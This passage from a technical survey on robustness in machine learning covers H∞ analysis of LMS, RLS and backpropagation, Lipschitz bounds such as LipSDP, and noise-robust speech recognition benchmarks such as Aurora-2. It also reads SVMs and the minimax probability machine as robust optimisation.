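The exact method is recursive least squares (RLS). After each example, it computes the weights that minimise the total squared error on all examples so far plus 1/μ times the squared distance from the initial weights. Under the same Gaussian assumptions, it has the lowest expected total squared prediction error.

The difference is easiest to see with one weight, every input equal to 1, and μ = 1. LMS then predicts that the next target will equal the last one, while RLS predicts the average of the initial guess and all the targets so far. Let the correct weight be 1 and the initial guess 0.

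If the disturbances are random with variance 1, averaging is far better. Over 100 steps, the expected total squared error is about 5 for RLS and 100 for LMS. A step size of 0.1 would reduce the LMS error to about 10, but the initial weight error would then count ten times as much in the guarantee.

Now suppose an opponent sets the first three targets to 0 and then stops. The input energy is 4, with one unit from the initial guess and three from the disturbance. LMS is wrong by 1 on the first four predictions and correct after that, so its total squared error is 4. RLS makes the same four errors, but the false targets stay in its average, and its later errors of 4/5, 4/6, 4/7 and so on bring its total squared error to about 7.5. A disturbance that fades gradually does more damage to RLS. Its worst amplification in this example approaches 4, by G. H. Hardy's classical inequality about averages.

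Hassibi and colleagues found the same pattern when they computed the worst disturbances for inputs that were randomly +1 or −1. With μ = 0.9, the H∞ norm of LMS stayed at 1 over 50 observations, while that of RLS was higher and kept rising. The worst disturbance for RLS competed with the true signal early on and then went to zero. With μ = 1.5, which violates the step-size condition, both methods amplified disturbances, LMS much more than RLS. Hassibi and colleagues conceded that such disturbances are contrived and may not occur in practice.

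Hassibi and Kailath (2001), in *H∞ bounds for least-squares estimators*, bounded how much RLS can amplify the energy of a disturbance. If RLS uses the current target in its estimate, the factor is at most four. If it must predict the target, the factor can be larger and depends on the data. Yasini and Pelckmans (2016), in *Worst-case Prediction Performance Analysis of the Kalman Filter*, restate the upper bound for predictions as (√r̄ + 1)². For RLS, r̄ is at most 1 + μX², where X is the length of the longest input. With μ = 0.9 and inputs of ±1, the bound is about 5.7. Hassibi and colleagues had earlier remarked that a disturbance of arbitrarily small energy could cause a large error in RLS, which is therefore too strong unless the inputs or μ can grow without limit.

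### Backpropagation, close to the answer

Hassibi, Sayed and Kailath, in *H∞ Optimality Criteria for LMS and Backpropagation*, extended the analysis to neural networks. They assume that the targets come from a network with unknown weights w, plus a disturbance. Write hᵢ(w) for the network's output on example i. Around the current weights,

$$h_i(w)=h_i(w_{i-1})+\nabla h_i(w_{i-1})\cdot(w-w_{i-1})+\text{remainder}$$

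Without the remainder, this would be a linear problem with the gradient ∇hᵢ as the input, and backpropagation would be LMS. Hassibi and colleagues therefore count the remainder as part of the disturbance. The LMS theorem then applies, but the disturbance now depends on how far the weights are from the correct ones.

The remainder shrinks with the square of that distance. For any ε > 0, the amplification is at most 1 + ε if the initial weights are close enough to w, every vᵢ is small enough, and the gradients keep varying in all directions. In this sense, backpropagation is locally H∞ optimal. Farther away, the algorithm can get stuck in a local minimum, where the errors continue forever and the amplification has no limit. Networks normally start from random weights, so the theorem applies to little of their training.

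Hassibi and Kailath's *H∞ Optimal Training Algorithms and their Relation to Backpropagation* derives algorithms that are optimal from any starting point. But each update requires all the previous weight estimates, so the memory needed keeps growing as training continues.

*A Stochastic Interpretation of Stochastic Mirror Descent* (2019) removes the restriction to nearby weights in another way. It gives a version of the theorem for a family of methods that includes stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train networks. This version holds for general losses and nonlinear models if the step size is small enough, and the best achievable ratio is again 1. It replaces the squared prediction error with the loss at w minus a linear estimate of that loss from the current weights. For a neural network this difference can be negative, so limiting the sum does not limit the errors.

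### Disturbed targets and altered inputs

The LMS guarantee covers errors in the targets while the filter is learning. It can also cover errors in the training inputs, because if the filter receives x + δ but the target belongs to x, the effect is the same as adding −δ·w to the disturbance.

However, the guarantee allows error in proportion to the disturbance. A single target that is wrong by 1,000 adds a million to the allowed squared error, and LMS shifts its weights in proportion to the error, so by Huber's standard it is no more robust than the mean. An opponent who slightly disturbs every target can also keep LMS making errors indefinitely. Hassibi and colleagues thought the result was most relevant to real-time data that can't be stored, as in noise cancellation. They contrasted this with pattern recognition, where designers train repeatedly on a fixed set of examples.

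The guarantee does not cover evasion. After learning stops, changing an input by δ changes the output by w·δ, which can be as large as ‖w‖‖δ‖, and the theorem does not keep ‖w‖ small. If the correct weights are large, LMS will learn them accurately from suitable examples.

### Bounding the amplification of a finished network

For a trained network, the quantity corresponding to the H∞ norm is the Lipschitz constant K, the largest ratio of the change in the output to the change in the input. The disturbance here is a change to the input and, as in robust optimisation, the bound must hold for every allowed disturbance.

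Computing K exactly is NP-hard, as *AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network* (2026) notes, and *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) describes the exact methods as taking exponential time. The product of the layers' norms is an upper bound that is easy to compute, but it can be far above K even for a tiny network. Suppose the first layer multiplies two inputs by 1 and 0.1, and the second multiplies the results by 0.1 and 1, with a ReLU in between. Each layer has norm 1, so the bound is 1. But the two layers together multiply each positive input by 0.1 and turn each negative input into 0, so K is 0.1.

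A method called LipSDP, which Mahyar Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, takes account of how the layers fit together. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, sets out the method. Compare two inputs that differ by Δx. In each hidden unit, the weighted sum changes by Δz and the output by Δa. The slope of a ReLU lies between 0 and 1, so Δa lies between 0 and Δz, which means that

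$$\Delta a\,(\Delta z-\Delta a)\ \ge\ 0$$

For a network with one hidden layer and output change Δy, the method looks for the smallest t for which some non-negative numbers Tⱼ, one per hidden unit, satisfy

$$\|\Delta y\|^2+2\sum_j T_j\,\Delta a_j(\Delta z_j-\Delta a_j)\ \le\ t\,\|\Delta x\|^2$$

for all values of Δx and Δa. In the real network the sum is never negative, so ‖Δy‖² is at most t‖Δx‖², and K is at most √t. Finding t is a semidefinite program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently at moderate sizes. In the two-layer example, T = (0.01, 1) gives t = 0.01, so the method finds the exact value of K, 0.1.

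This line of work draws on the theory behind H∞, though not on the LMS theorem. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) derives LipSDP from integral quadratic constraints and the S-procedure, both tools of robust control, the field for which Zames proposed the H∞ norm. Integral quadratic constraints describe a nonlinear component by inequalities like the one for Δa, and the S-procedure combines such inequalities into a single condition. The original method mistakenly allowed a more general matrix in place of the separate numbers Tⱼ, and other researchers found counterexamples to that version. The 2025 paper avoids this error. The product of layer norms relies only on the fact that the norm of a product of matrices is at most the product of their norms, which requires no control theory.

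Some current applications are also in control. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) uses LipSDP to compute an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of a learned heating and cooling controller. The power-flow paper adapts the method to the inputs that a particular equipment failure would affect, because a network that is sensitive overall can still react little to those inputs. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) studies networks inside feedback loops, where a disturbance can pass through the network many times because each output influences later inputs.

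## Speech recognisers trained in quiet and used in noise

Speech recognisers in the 1990s did well on clean recordings like those they were trained on, but failed in cars, in crowds and over telephones. Engineers could record these disturbances, so they measured robustness by adding noise to speech and counting the errors, whereas the bounds in the previous section hold for every disturbance within a limit.

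### Why noise confuses a recogniser

The usual measure of noise is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels (dB):

$$\text{SNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{\text{energy of the speech}}{\text{energy of the noise}}$$

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, the speech has 100 times the energy of the noise. At 10 dB it has ten times the energy, and at 0 dB the two are equal. Droppo and Acero write in their handbook chapter *Environmental Robustness* that a recording above 30 dB sounds almost free of noise.

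A typical recogniser of the period cut a recording into frames of about 30 milliseconds and described each frame by about a dozen numbers called cepstral coefficients. These summarise how the logarithm of the sound's energy varies across frequencies. For each word in a small vocabulary, the recogniser had a hidden Markov model, a chain of states that corresponded roughly to the successive sounds of the word. Each state had a mean and a variance for every coefficient, estimated from training recordings. The recogniser calculated how probable a new recording was under each model and chose the word whose model gave the highest probability.

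Because of the logarithm, noise distorts these numbers unevenly. Suppose the speech has an energy of 100 in one frequency band and 1 in another, and noise adds 10 to both. The natural logarithm rises by only 0.1 in the first band but by 2.4 in the second. This flattens the contrast between loud and quiet bands that the coefficients describe. A recogniser trained in quiet compares the flattened pattern with means it learned from clean speech.

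### Letting each word model drift

Engineers could model the noise or try to remove it, but both required knowing something about it. In *A Minimax Classification Approach with Application to Robust Speech Recognition* (1993), Merhav and Lee looked for a method that would work whatever had caused the mismatch. They started from Huber's minimax approach to statistics, which allowed a fraction of the data to come from an arbitrary distribution. Merhav and Lee instead kept the form of each word model and allowed its parameters to shift.

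Let λᵢ be the trained parameters for word i, pᵢ the word's prior probability and P_λ(x) the probability of recording x under parameters λ. The ordinary recogniser picks the word with the largest pᵢP_λᵢ(x). Merhav and Lee surround each λᵢ with a neighbourhood Λᵢ and pick the word with the largest

$$p_i\,\max_{\lambda\in\Lambda_i}P_\lambda(x)$$

Only the means can shift, and the mean of coefficient number l can shift by at most Cρˡ/l in either direction, where C sets the size of the neighbourhood and ρ sets its shape. This form comes from a bound on how much the coefficients of two spectra can differ, and it fits the observation that noise affects the higher coefficients less. With C = 4 and ρ = 0.8, the first coefficient can shift by 3.2, the second by 1.28 and the twelfth by 0.02.

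To find the best version of a word model for a given recording, the recogniser proceeds as follows:

1. It matches each frame to a state, using the trained means.
2. For each state, it averages each coefficient over the frames matched to that state.
3. If the average lies within the permitted range, it becomes the new mean. Otherwise, the new mean is the nearest end of the range.
4. It repeats the process with the new means until they settle, which took between one and five rounds.

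Letting the means move can change the recogniser's decision. Suppose that two equally common words have one state each and two coefficients with equal variances. Word A has means (0, 0) and word B has means (4, 2). Noise shifts a recording of A to (3, 0). Its squared distance is 9 from A and 5 from B, so the ordinary recogniser outputs B. If each word's first mean can move by up to 3 and its second by up to 0.5, A's means can move to (3, 0) and match the recording exactly. B's means can get no closer than (3, 1.5), a squared distance of 2.25, so the recogniser correctly outputs A.

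Merhav and Lee proved that as recordings get longer, no other rule's worst-case error probability can fall at a faster exponential rate than their rule's. The worst case is the most damaging choice of λ within each neighbourhood. Because this error probability is hard to minimise directly, their rule instead exactly minimises a larger quantity, in which λ can be chosen afresh for every recording. If a finite grid of parameter values represents the neighbourhoods, the larger quantity is at most the true worst case multiplied by the number of grid points. That number grows more slowly than exponentially with the length of the recording, so it doesn't affect the rate.

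Merhav and Lee's recogniser sets how far to shift each word model after it receives the disturbed recording, whereas most models that face a disturbance at test time are fixed before the disturbance occurs.

They tested it on the ten English digits, with four speakers and 400 test recordings. The training data were clean, and a computer added white noise, which has equal energy at all frequencies, to the test recordings.

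| SNR | Errors, ordinary rule | Errors, minimax rule |
|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 0.25% | 0% |
| 30 dB | 1% | 0.5% |
| 20 dB | 4.75% | 2.75% |
| 15 dB | 12.75% | 4.5% |
| 10 dB | 21.25% | 6.5% |
| 5 dB | 35.5% | 11.75% |

These figures somewhat overstate the method's performance, since Merhav and Lee report results for the best values of C and ρ at each noise level. The choice wasn't critical, however. At 10 dB, 78 of the 80 combinations they tried beat the ordinary rule, and the other two, which had very large neighbourhoods, did worse.

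The method also helped without added noise. When a recogniser was trained on one collection of telephone speech and tested on another recorded under different conditions, the method cut the error rate from 11.1 to 7.3 per cent, and from 3 to 1 per cent with the collections swapped. A recogniser designed specifically for noise still did better in noise, matching the minimax scores at an SNR about 5 dB lower.

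Merhav and Lee found no significant improvement on letters whose names rhyme, such as B, D and P. They suggested that the models of these letters are so close together that even small neighbourhoods around them overlap, so a recording could fit either letter perfectly. The same difficulty arises with any perturbation set, since no classifier can be robust to changes large enough to turn one class into another.

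Merhav and Lee's method was also hard to extend from isolated words to connected speech. *A minimax search algorithm for robust continuous speech recognition* (2000) addressed this by applying the rule repeatedly to partial word sequences during the search. *Upper and lower bounds on the mean of noisy speech* (2002) replaced the generic neighbourhood with one calculated from limits on the effect of additive noise, and found that this worked quite well in a moving car.

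### Aurora-2 and training on many noises

Researchers needed a common test to compare such methods. In 2000, Hans-Günter Hirsch and David Pearce described one called Aurora-2, which grew out of work on a European telecommunications standard. It consists of spoken strings of English digits, reduced to telephone quality and mixed with recorded noise at six signal-to-noise ratios from 20 dB down to −5 dB. At −5 dB, the noise has about three times the energy of the speech.

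One of the two training sets is clean, and the other contains the same four kinds of noise as test set A: subway, babble (many people talking at once), car and exhibition hall. Test set B has four other noises, from a restaurant, a street, an airport and a railway station. Test set C has one noise from each group and changes the frequency response of the channel, as a different telephone might. ISLRN's catalogue entry *AURORA Project Database 2.0* lists the test with unfamiliar noises among the additions to an earlier version. Without that test, a method could have scored well by learning four particular noises.

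The table gives Droppo and Acero's results for a standard recogniser, converted from word accuracy to errors.

| SNR | Clean training, set A | Clean training, set B | Mixed training, set A (familiar noises) | Mixed training, set B (new noises) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 20 dB | 5.0% | 8.3% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| 15 dB | 14.8% | 21.9% | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| 10 dB | 35.5% | 44.3% | 3.1% | 5.1% |
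| 5 dB | 65.4% | 70.8% | 8.1% | 11.6% |
| 0 dB | 86.4% | 90.3% | 29.5% | 30.6% |
| −5 dB | 94.1% | 95.9% | 69.7% | 67.0% |

Even at 20 dB, where the noise would hardly bother a listener, the clean-trained recogniser made about 14 times as many errors as in quiet, averaged over the three sets. Over the levels from 0 to 20 dB, mixed training removed 79 per cent of the errors on noises included in the training data and 78 per cent on new ones. It made recognition of clean speech only slightly worse. On set C it removed 62 per cent of the errors, so training with noise helped less against a change of channel.

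The reference results in *Model-based compensation of the additive noise for continuous speech recognition* (Segura, de la Torre and colleagues, 2001) show the same pattern. Mixed training removed about 69 per cent of the errors on both test sets A and B.

More specialised methods generalised less well to new noises. In *Evaluation of the SPLICE Algorithm on the Aurora2 Database*, Droppo, Deng and Acero (2001) learned corrections for noisy features by comparing clean and noisy versions of the same utterances, using only the four noises in set A. With a recogniser trained on clean speech, the corrections cut errors by 66 per cent on set A and 57 per cent on set B. With mixed training, they cut errors by another 23 per cent on set A but raised them by 31 per cent on set B. The corrections had become too specific to the noises in set A, which showed only because the benchmark included others.

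Segura and colleagues estimated the noise from the first tenth of a second of each recording and subtracted its expected effect. This reduced errors for recognisers trained on clean speech but increased them for those trained on mixed data. The noise typically changed by 2 dB between the beginning and end of an utterance, and sometimes by more than 10 dB, so the estimate soon became inaccurate.

Methods that did well on Aurora-2, where the noise was mixed in by computer, also tended to do well on a companion benchmark recorded in real cars, so Droppo and Acero found concerns about its realism largely unfounded. The tiny vocabulary mattered more, because some methods that worked for digits failed or became too slow with thousands of words. Hirsch (2001), in *Experimental Framework for the Performance Evaluation of Speech Recognition Front-ends*, based a later benchmark on sentences from the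 *Wall Street Journal* with a vocabulary of 5,000 words to test this.

### People in the same noise

Comparing recognisers with human listeners shows how much of the difficulty comes from the recordings and how much from the recogniser. *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (Lippmann, 1997) collected studies that tested people and machines on the same or similar material. In one, both transcribed *Wall Street Journal* sentences mixed with noise from a car travelling at about 60 miles an hour. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB, people got about 1 per cent of the words wrong, roughly the same as in quiet. The machine got 12.8 per cent wrong, even though it had adapted to a sample of the noise. Without adaptation, machine error rates exceeded 40 per cent.

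The difference was even greater for isolated digits at 0 dB. People misrecognised less than 1 per cent of them, the best adapted machine 40 per cent, and machines without adaptation almost all of them. In quiet, the machines' error rate had been about 2 per cent.

Lippmann's comparison favoured the machines by using the best recogniser for each task, often one tuned to that task. The listeners also had advantages, such as being able to replay the sentences. Neither side's advantages could account for a gap this large. The recordings still contained the information needed to identify the words, but the machines failed to use it. Researchers studying adversarial examples rely on a similar comparison when they count a misclassified image as an error because a person would still recognise it.

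### From recorded noise to chosen perturbations

Aurora-2 measures average performance under recorded noise. Nobody searched for the most harmful sound at a given SNR, so a low error rate at 10 dB doesn't limit the error rate an opponent could cause at 10 dB, or even at 40 dB, where the noise is much quieter. Merhav and Lee did consider a worst case, but their opponent can only shift the means of a word model, and the recording is then drawn at random from that model. This gives their opponent far less freedom than an attacker who chooses the waveform itself.

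Image researchers adopted the same kind of test in 2019, when Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich released ImageNet-C. It applies 15 corruptions, including random noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, to the ImageNet test photographs at five levels of severity. As with set B, the models are not supposed to train on the corruptions used in the test. ResNet-50 classifies about 76 per cent of the clean photographs correctly but only about 39 per cent of the corrupted ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that networks had become more accurate since 2012 but still lost about as much accuracy to corruption as before. They also found that one defence against adversarial examples, although attackers had already defeated it, made a network considerably more stable under ordinary perturbations.

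Robustness to random noise and robustness to deliberate perturbations are related, but only weakly in practice. Nicolas Ford and colleagues showed in 2019 that an image classifier's error rate in Gaussian noise roughly predicts the distance to its nearest errors, in line with the flat-boundary formula used in randomized smoothing. By that formula, cutting the error rate from 1 to 0.01 per cent increases the distance to the boundary only from 2.3 to 3.7 standard deviations of the noise. An attacker would therefore need a perturbation only 60 per cent larger, despite the hundredfold reduction in errors under noise.

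Training a model to resist one kind of disturbance can make it less robust to another. Dong Yin and colleagues found in 2019 that adversarial training and training on Gaussian noise both made image classifiers more robust to corruptions that mainly affect fine detail, such as noise and some kinds of blur. Both methods also made the classifiers less robust to fog and changes in contrast, which alter an image on a larger scale.

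Developers of speech recognisers have since applied the idea behind mixed training on a much larger scale. OpenAI trained its Whisper recogniser, released in 2022, on 680,000 hours of varied audio from the internet. Many models trained on a standard set of clean recordings did better than Whisper in quiet, but Whisper outperformed them all when pub noise brought the signal-to-noise ratio below 10 dB. In 2025, Muhammad Shah and colleagues presented Speech Robust Bench, which extends such tests to 114 perturbations. They found that larger models tend to be more robust.

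Raphael Olivier and Bhiksha Raj found in 2022 that Whisper's robustness did not extend to deliberate perturbations. With perturbations at an SNR of 35 to 45 dB, they could greatly increase its errors or make it transcribe a sentence of their choice. At 40 dB, such a perturbation has a thousandth of the energy of pub noise at 10 dB.

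## The support vector machine as robust optimisation

Finding the smallest perturbation that makes a large network such as Whisper fail requires a search, which may miss it, but for a linear classifier a single division gives its exact size. The support vector machine (SVM), which Bernhard Boser, Isabelle Guyon and Vladimir Vapnik presented in 1992, chooses the linear classifier that makes this smallest perturbation as large as possible on the training data. Its inventors wanted accuracy on new data, but about ten years later specialists in optimisation pointed out that the same calculation also solves a worst-case problem.

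### The margin as a tolerable perturbation

A linear classifier for two classes, labelled +1 and −1, computes f(x) = w·x + b and answers with the sign. The signed score y f(x) is positive when the answer is right. If an opponent adds δ to the input, the signed score changes by y w·δ. Of all perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of at most ρ, the most harmful one heads straight for the boundary and lowers the signed score by ρ‖w‖₂. No such perturbation can take the input across the boundary exactly when

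$$y\,f(x)\ \ge\ \rho\,\|w\|_2$$

The largest tolerable ρ is therefore the signed score divided by ‖w‖₂. It is also the input's distance from the boundary, or its margin.

The SVM looks for the largest ρ that every training point can tolerate. Multiplying w and b by the same positive number leaves the boundary where it was, so the designer can fix the scale by making the smallest signed score equal to 1. The tolerable size is then 1/‖w‖₂, and the best classifier solves

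$$\min_{w,b}\ \|w\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\ge 1\ \text{ for every } i$$

This is the textbook form of the SVM for classes that a flat boundary can separate.

A different limit on the opponent changes which norm of w applies. The table uses a classifier with w = (3, 4) and an input with label +1 and a signed score of 10.

| Limit on the perturbation | Norm of w | Tolerable size | Perturbation that reaches the boundary |
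|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | ℓ2: 5 | 10/5 = 2 | (−1.2, −1.6) |
| ℓ∞ | ℓ1: 7 | 10/7 ≈ 1.43 | (−1.43, −1.43) |
| ℓ1 | ℓ∞: 4 | 10/4 = 2.5 | (0, −2.5) |

Under the ℓ∞ limit the opponent moves both features by the full amount, and under the ℓ1 limit it moves only the feature with the larger weight, by the full amount. The norm in the second column is called the dual of the norm in the first. *Provable Robustness of Adversarial Training for Learning Halfspaces with Noise* (Zou, Frei and Gu, 2021) gives a formula for the worst perturbation under any ℓp limit.

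The choice of limit can also change which classifier is best. Suppose the two training points are (2, 1) in the positive class and (−2, −1) in the negative. The best weights against ℓ2 perturbations are proportional to (2, 1), and each point can then move about 2.24 before reaching the decision boundary. With the same weights, an ℓ∞ change of only 5/3, or about 1.67, is enough to reach it. Weights of (1, 0) raise this distance to 2 by ignoring the second feature. An ℓ∞ limit lets the opponent change every feature by the full amount, so a weak feature with a nonzero weight does little to separate the classes but gives the opponent another way to move the score.

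All these guarantees concern the training points, so they protect a new input only if it lies close enough to a training point of its own class.

### Optimisation with uncertain data

The worst-case reading of the SVM came from robust optimisation, in which the constraints must hold for every value of the uncertain data in a given set. In *Robust Convex Optimization*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998) developed a general theory of such problems. They noted that an acceptable solution is defined in the same way in robust control, the engineering field behind the H∞ norm. They knew of little earlier work in mathematical programming, apart from a very conservative version that went back to a 1973 note by A. L. Soyster.

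One of their examples is a framework of bars that sticks out from a wall and carries a load at its tip. They measured how much it gives way by its compliance, which is lower for a stiffer structure. The best design for the planned load had a compliance of 1, but a force a tenth as large, applied elsewhere, could produce a compliance of more than 3,000. They then designed a framework for both the planned load and every force up to that smaller size. Its compliance was 1.0024 under the planned load and at most 1.003 under the small forces, so guarding against the small forces made the framework only slightly less stiff under the planned load.

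A robust problem has infinitely many constraints, one for each possible value of the data, and looks impossible to solve. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski showed that the shape of the uncertainty set decides whether it is. Take the constraint a·x ≤ c, where a may lie anywhere in an ellipsoid with centre â and a shape given by the matrix P. The largest value of a·x over the ellipsoid is â·x + ‖Pᵀx‖₂, by the same argument as for the margin, so a single constraint replaces the infinite family:

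$$\hat a\cdot x+\|P^{\mathsf T}x\|_2\ \le\ c$$

A problem with a linear objective and constraints of this kind is a second-order cone program, which computers can solve efficiently. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski worked this case out in detail in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*.

Meanwhile, El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997), in *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*, had applied the approach to fitting a line or plane to data. Let the rows of X be the training inputs and t the targets, and let an opponent add a matrix Δ to X. If the squares of all the entries of Δ may add up to at most ρ², then

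$$\max_{\Delta}\ \|(X+\Delta)w-t\|_2\ =\ \|Xw-t\|_2+\rho\,\|w\|_2$$

Minimising the right-hand side gives the same weights as ridge regression with a penalty of λ‖w‖², where λ is ρ‖Xw − t‖₂/‖w‖₂ at the solution. Bishop had derived ridge regression from random noise, whereas El Ghaoui and Lebret derived it from a worst-case disturbance. With their version, the designer can also work out how strong the penalty should be from the size of the errors in the data. *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2017) says that El Ghaoui and Lebret seem to have been the first to discover the close connection between robustness and regularisation.

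Laurent El Ghaoui (2002) applied the idea to classifiers in an October lecture, *Robust Convex Optimization in Classification Problems*. He described the SVM as a way of handling noise in the data points. Each point may lie anywhere in a sphere around its recorded position, and the SVM finds the largest spheres for which a flat boundary can still separate the classes. Replacing the spheres with boxes turns the problem into minimising an ℓ1 norm, which is a linear program. With ellipsoids of shape P, the norm to minimise is ‖Pᵀw‖₂.

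With ellipsoids, a designer can use knowledge about the disturbance. Suppose the second feature in the example above comes from an instrument ten times as accurate as the first. The relevant length is then that of (3, 0.4), about 3.03, and the tolerable size rises from 2 to 3.3, measured in units of the first feature's error. A classifier trained this way can rely more on the accurate feature. Practitioners often do something similar, without thinking of it as robustness, when they divide each feature by its spread before training an SVM. This amounts to assuming that features with a large spread also have large disturbances.

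### Knowing only means and covariances

El Ghaoui's lecture also covered a classifier that assumes much less about where inputs will fall. It needs only each class's mean and covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Many very different distributions share the same mean and covariance. In *Minimax Probability Machine* (2001), Lanckriet, Bhattacharyya and colleagues chose the boundary with the lowest error probability under the worst of these distributions.

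With a single class, the worst case follows from a sharpened form of Chebyshev's inequality. If the boundary lies d standard deviations from the class mean, the probability of landing on the wrong side is at most

$$\frac{1}{1+d^2}$$

At two standard deviations the limit is 20 per cent, compared with 2.3 per cent for a normal distribution. The distribution that reaches the limit puts 20 per cent of the inputs exactly on the boundary and the other 80 per cent half a standard deviation from the mean, on the side away from the boundary.

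For two classes, the minimax probability machine (MPM) makes the smaller of the two distances as large as possible. Suppose a single feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in one class, and mean 12 and standard deviation 3 in the other. A boundary halfway between the means, at 6, limits the error to 2.7 per cent for the first class but only to 20 per cent for the second. The MPM puts the boundary at 3, three standard deviations from each class's mean, and limits the error to 10 per cent for each class.

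With many features, the direction w also matters. The standard deviation of the score w·x is √(wᵀΣw), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the class. For both means to lie at least κ standard deviations from the boundary, the distance between them must satisfy

$$w\cdot(\mu_+-\mu_-)\ \ge\ \kappa\left(\sqrt{w^{\mathsf T}\Sigma_+w}+\sqrt{w^{\mathsf T}\Sigma_-w}\right)$$

The scale of w is again arbitrary, so Lanckriet and colleagues set the left-hand side to 1. The largest κ is then one divided by the smallest possible value of the sum in brackets:

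$$\frac1\kappa\ =\ \min_w\ \sqrt{w^{\mathsf T}\Sigma_+w}+\sqrt{w^{\mathsf T}\Sigma_-w}\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\cdot(\mu_+-\mu_-)=1$$

This is a second-order cone program, which takes about as much computation to solve as training an SVM. The solution gives both the boundary and an upper bound of 1/(1 + κ²) on its error.

In the lecture, El Ghaoui pictured the solution as two ellipsoids that grow from the class means until they touch. The MPM thus resembles an SVM with one large ellipsoid for each class instead of a small sphere around each training point. In his example the ellipsoids touch at κ = 2.87, so the error is at most 1/(1 + 2.87²), or about 10.8 per cent. If both classes were normally distributed, the same criterion would give the same boundary, but the error would be only about 0.2 per cent.

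Lanckriet and colleagues tested the MPM on five standard data sets. They also used a version with a kernel, which lets a linear method draw curved boundaries. A kernel method in effect converts each input x into a longer list of features, Φ(x), and separates the classes with a flat boundary in the space of those features. It never has to compute Φ(x), because it needs only the products k(x, x′) = Φ(x)·Φ(x′). For the Gaussian kernel, this product depends on the distance between x and x′ and falls quickly as they move apart.

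| Data set | Linear MPM: guaranteed | Linear MPM: measured | Linear SVM | Gaussian MPM: guaranteed | Gaussian MPM: measured | Gaussian SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twonorm (artificial) | 80.2% | 96.0% | 95.6% | 83.6% | 97.2% | 97.4% |
| Breast cancer | 84.4% | 97.2% | 92.6% | 92.7% | 97.3% | 98.5% |
| Ionosphere | 63.3% | 85.4% | 87.8% | 89.9% | 93.0% | 91.5% |
| Pima diabetes | 31.2% | 73.8% | 70.1% | 33.0% | 74.6% | 75.3% |
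| Sonar | 62.4% | 75.1% | 75.9% | 87.1% | 89.8% | 86.7% |

The measured figures are accuracies on test data, averaged over 50 random splits for the MPM. The two methods did about equally well. The linear MPM beat the linear SVM on three of the five data sets, and the Gaussian MPM beat the Gaussian SVM on two. Measured accuracy was always above the guarantee, sometimes far above it. For the diabetes data, the guaranteed accuracy was below the 50% expected from random guessing.

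### What happens when the estimates are wrong

The guarantee assumes that the means and covariances are correct, but in practice they are estimated from a limited sample. The 2001 paper did not settle the consequences of errors in these estimates. *A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification* (Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and colleagues, 2002) also guards against such errors. *Robust Novelty Detection with Single-Class MPM* (Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and Jordan) derives the result step by step.

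Suppose the true covariance matrix differs from the estimate Σ₀ by a matrix whose squared entries add up to at most ρ². The largest variance that the score can then have is

$$\max_{\Sigma}\ w^{\mathsf T}\Sigma w\ =\ w^{\mathsf T}\Sigma_0w+\rho\,\|w\|_2^2$$

The robust MPM is therefore the ordinary MPM with ρ added to each diagonal entry of both covariance matrices. Statisticians had long used this correction to stabilise calculations with them. It is another form of regularisation, since it penalises large weights.

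If the errors are instead in the means, and each mean may be off by up to ν standard deviations in any direction, κ falls to κ − ν but the best boundary stays the same. Moving it away from one class would only bring it closer to the other, whose mean is just as uncertain. In El Ghaoui's example, ν = 1.87 reduces κ from 2.87 to 1 and raises the limit on the error from 10.8 to 50 per cent.

These errors matter in practice. The novelty-detection paper used a single-class MPM, which draws a region meant to contain a given share of one class and treats everything outside it as unfamiliar. The MPM rejected far too many genuine members of the class when it made no allowance for errors in the covariance. When it allowed for those errors, but not for errors in the mean, its guarantees held on every data set except sonar, where a setting that should have rejected at most 10 per cent of genuine examples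 of one class rejected 37.4 per cent.

Researchers have continued to extend the approach. The MPM gives both classes the same worst-case accuracy, which is wasteful when one class is much more common. *The minimum error minimax probability machine* removes this restriction and so obtains a tighter guarantee. *Efficient Large-Scale Learning of Minimax Risk Classifiers* (2025) considers all distributions under which the averages of certain features are close to those in the training data. *Globalized distributionally robust chance-constrained support vector machine based on core sets* (2025) combines means and covariances with the SVM, and allows each constraint to fail with a small probability. *Coverage-Validity-Aware Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) approximates a black-box model with a linear classifier closely related to the MPM, then recommends changes that would reverse the model's decision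 and should still work after the model is updated. It shows that one kind of uncertainty about the covariances again produces an ℓ2 penalty.

### One budget for all the data, or one for each input

The spheres in El Ghaoui's lecture require classes that a flat boundary can separate, and most real data sets overlap. The usual SVM for overlapping classes allows violations at a price. It charges each example the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)), which is zero for signed scores of at least 1 and rises steadily below that, and it adds a penalty on the norm of w. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that this classifier is also the solution of a robust problem. Let an opponent disturb the m training inputs by δ₁, …, δₘ, with a limit c on the sum of the lengths. If no flat boundary separates the classes, then for every w and b,

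$$\max_{\sum_i\|\delta_i\|_2\le c}\ \sum_{i=1}^m \max\big(0,\,1-y_if(x_i+\delta_i)\big)\ =\ \sum_{i=1}^m \max\big(0,\,1-y_if(x_i)\big)+c\,\|w\|_2$$

Standard SVMs penalise ‖w‖² instead, but this gives the same set of solutions as c varies.

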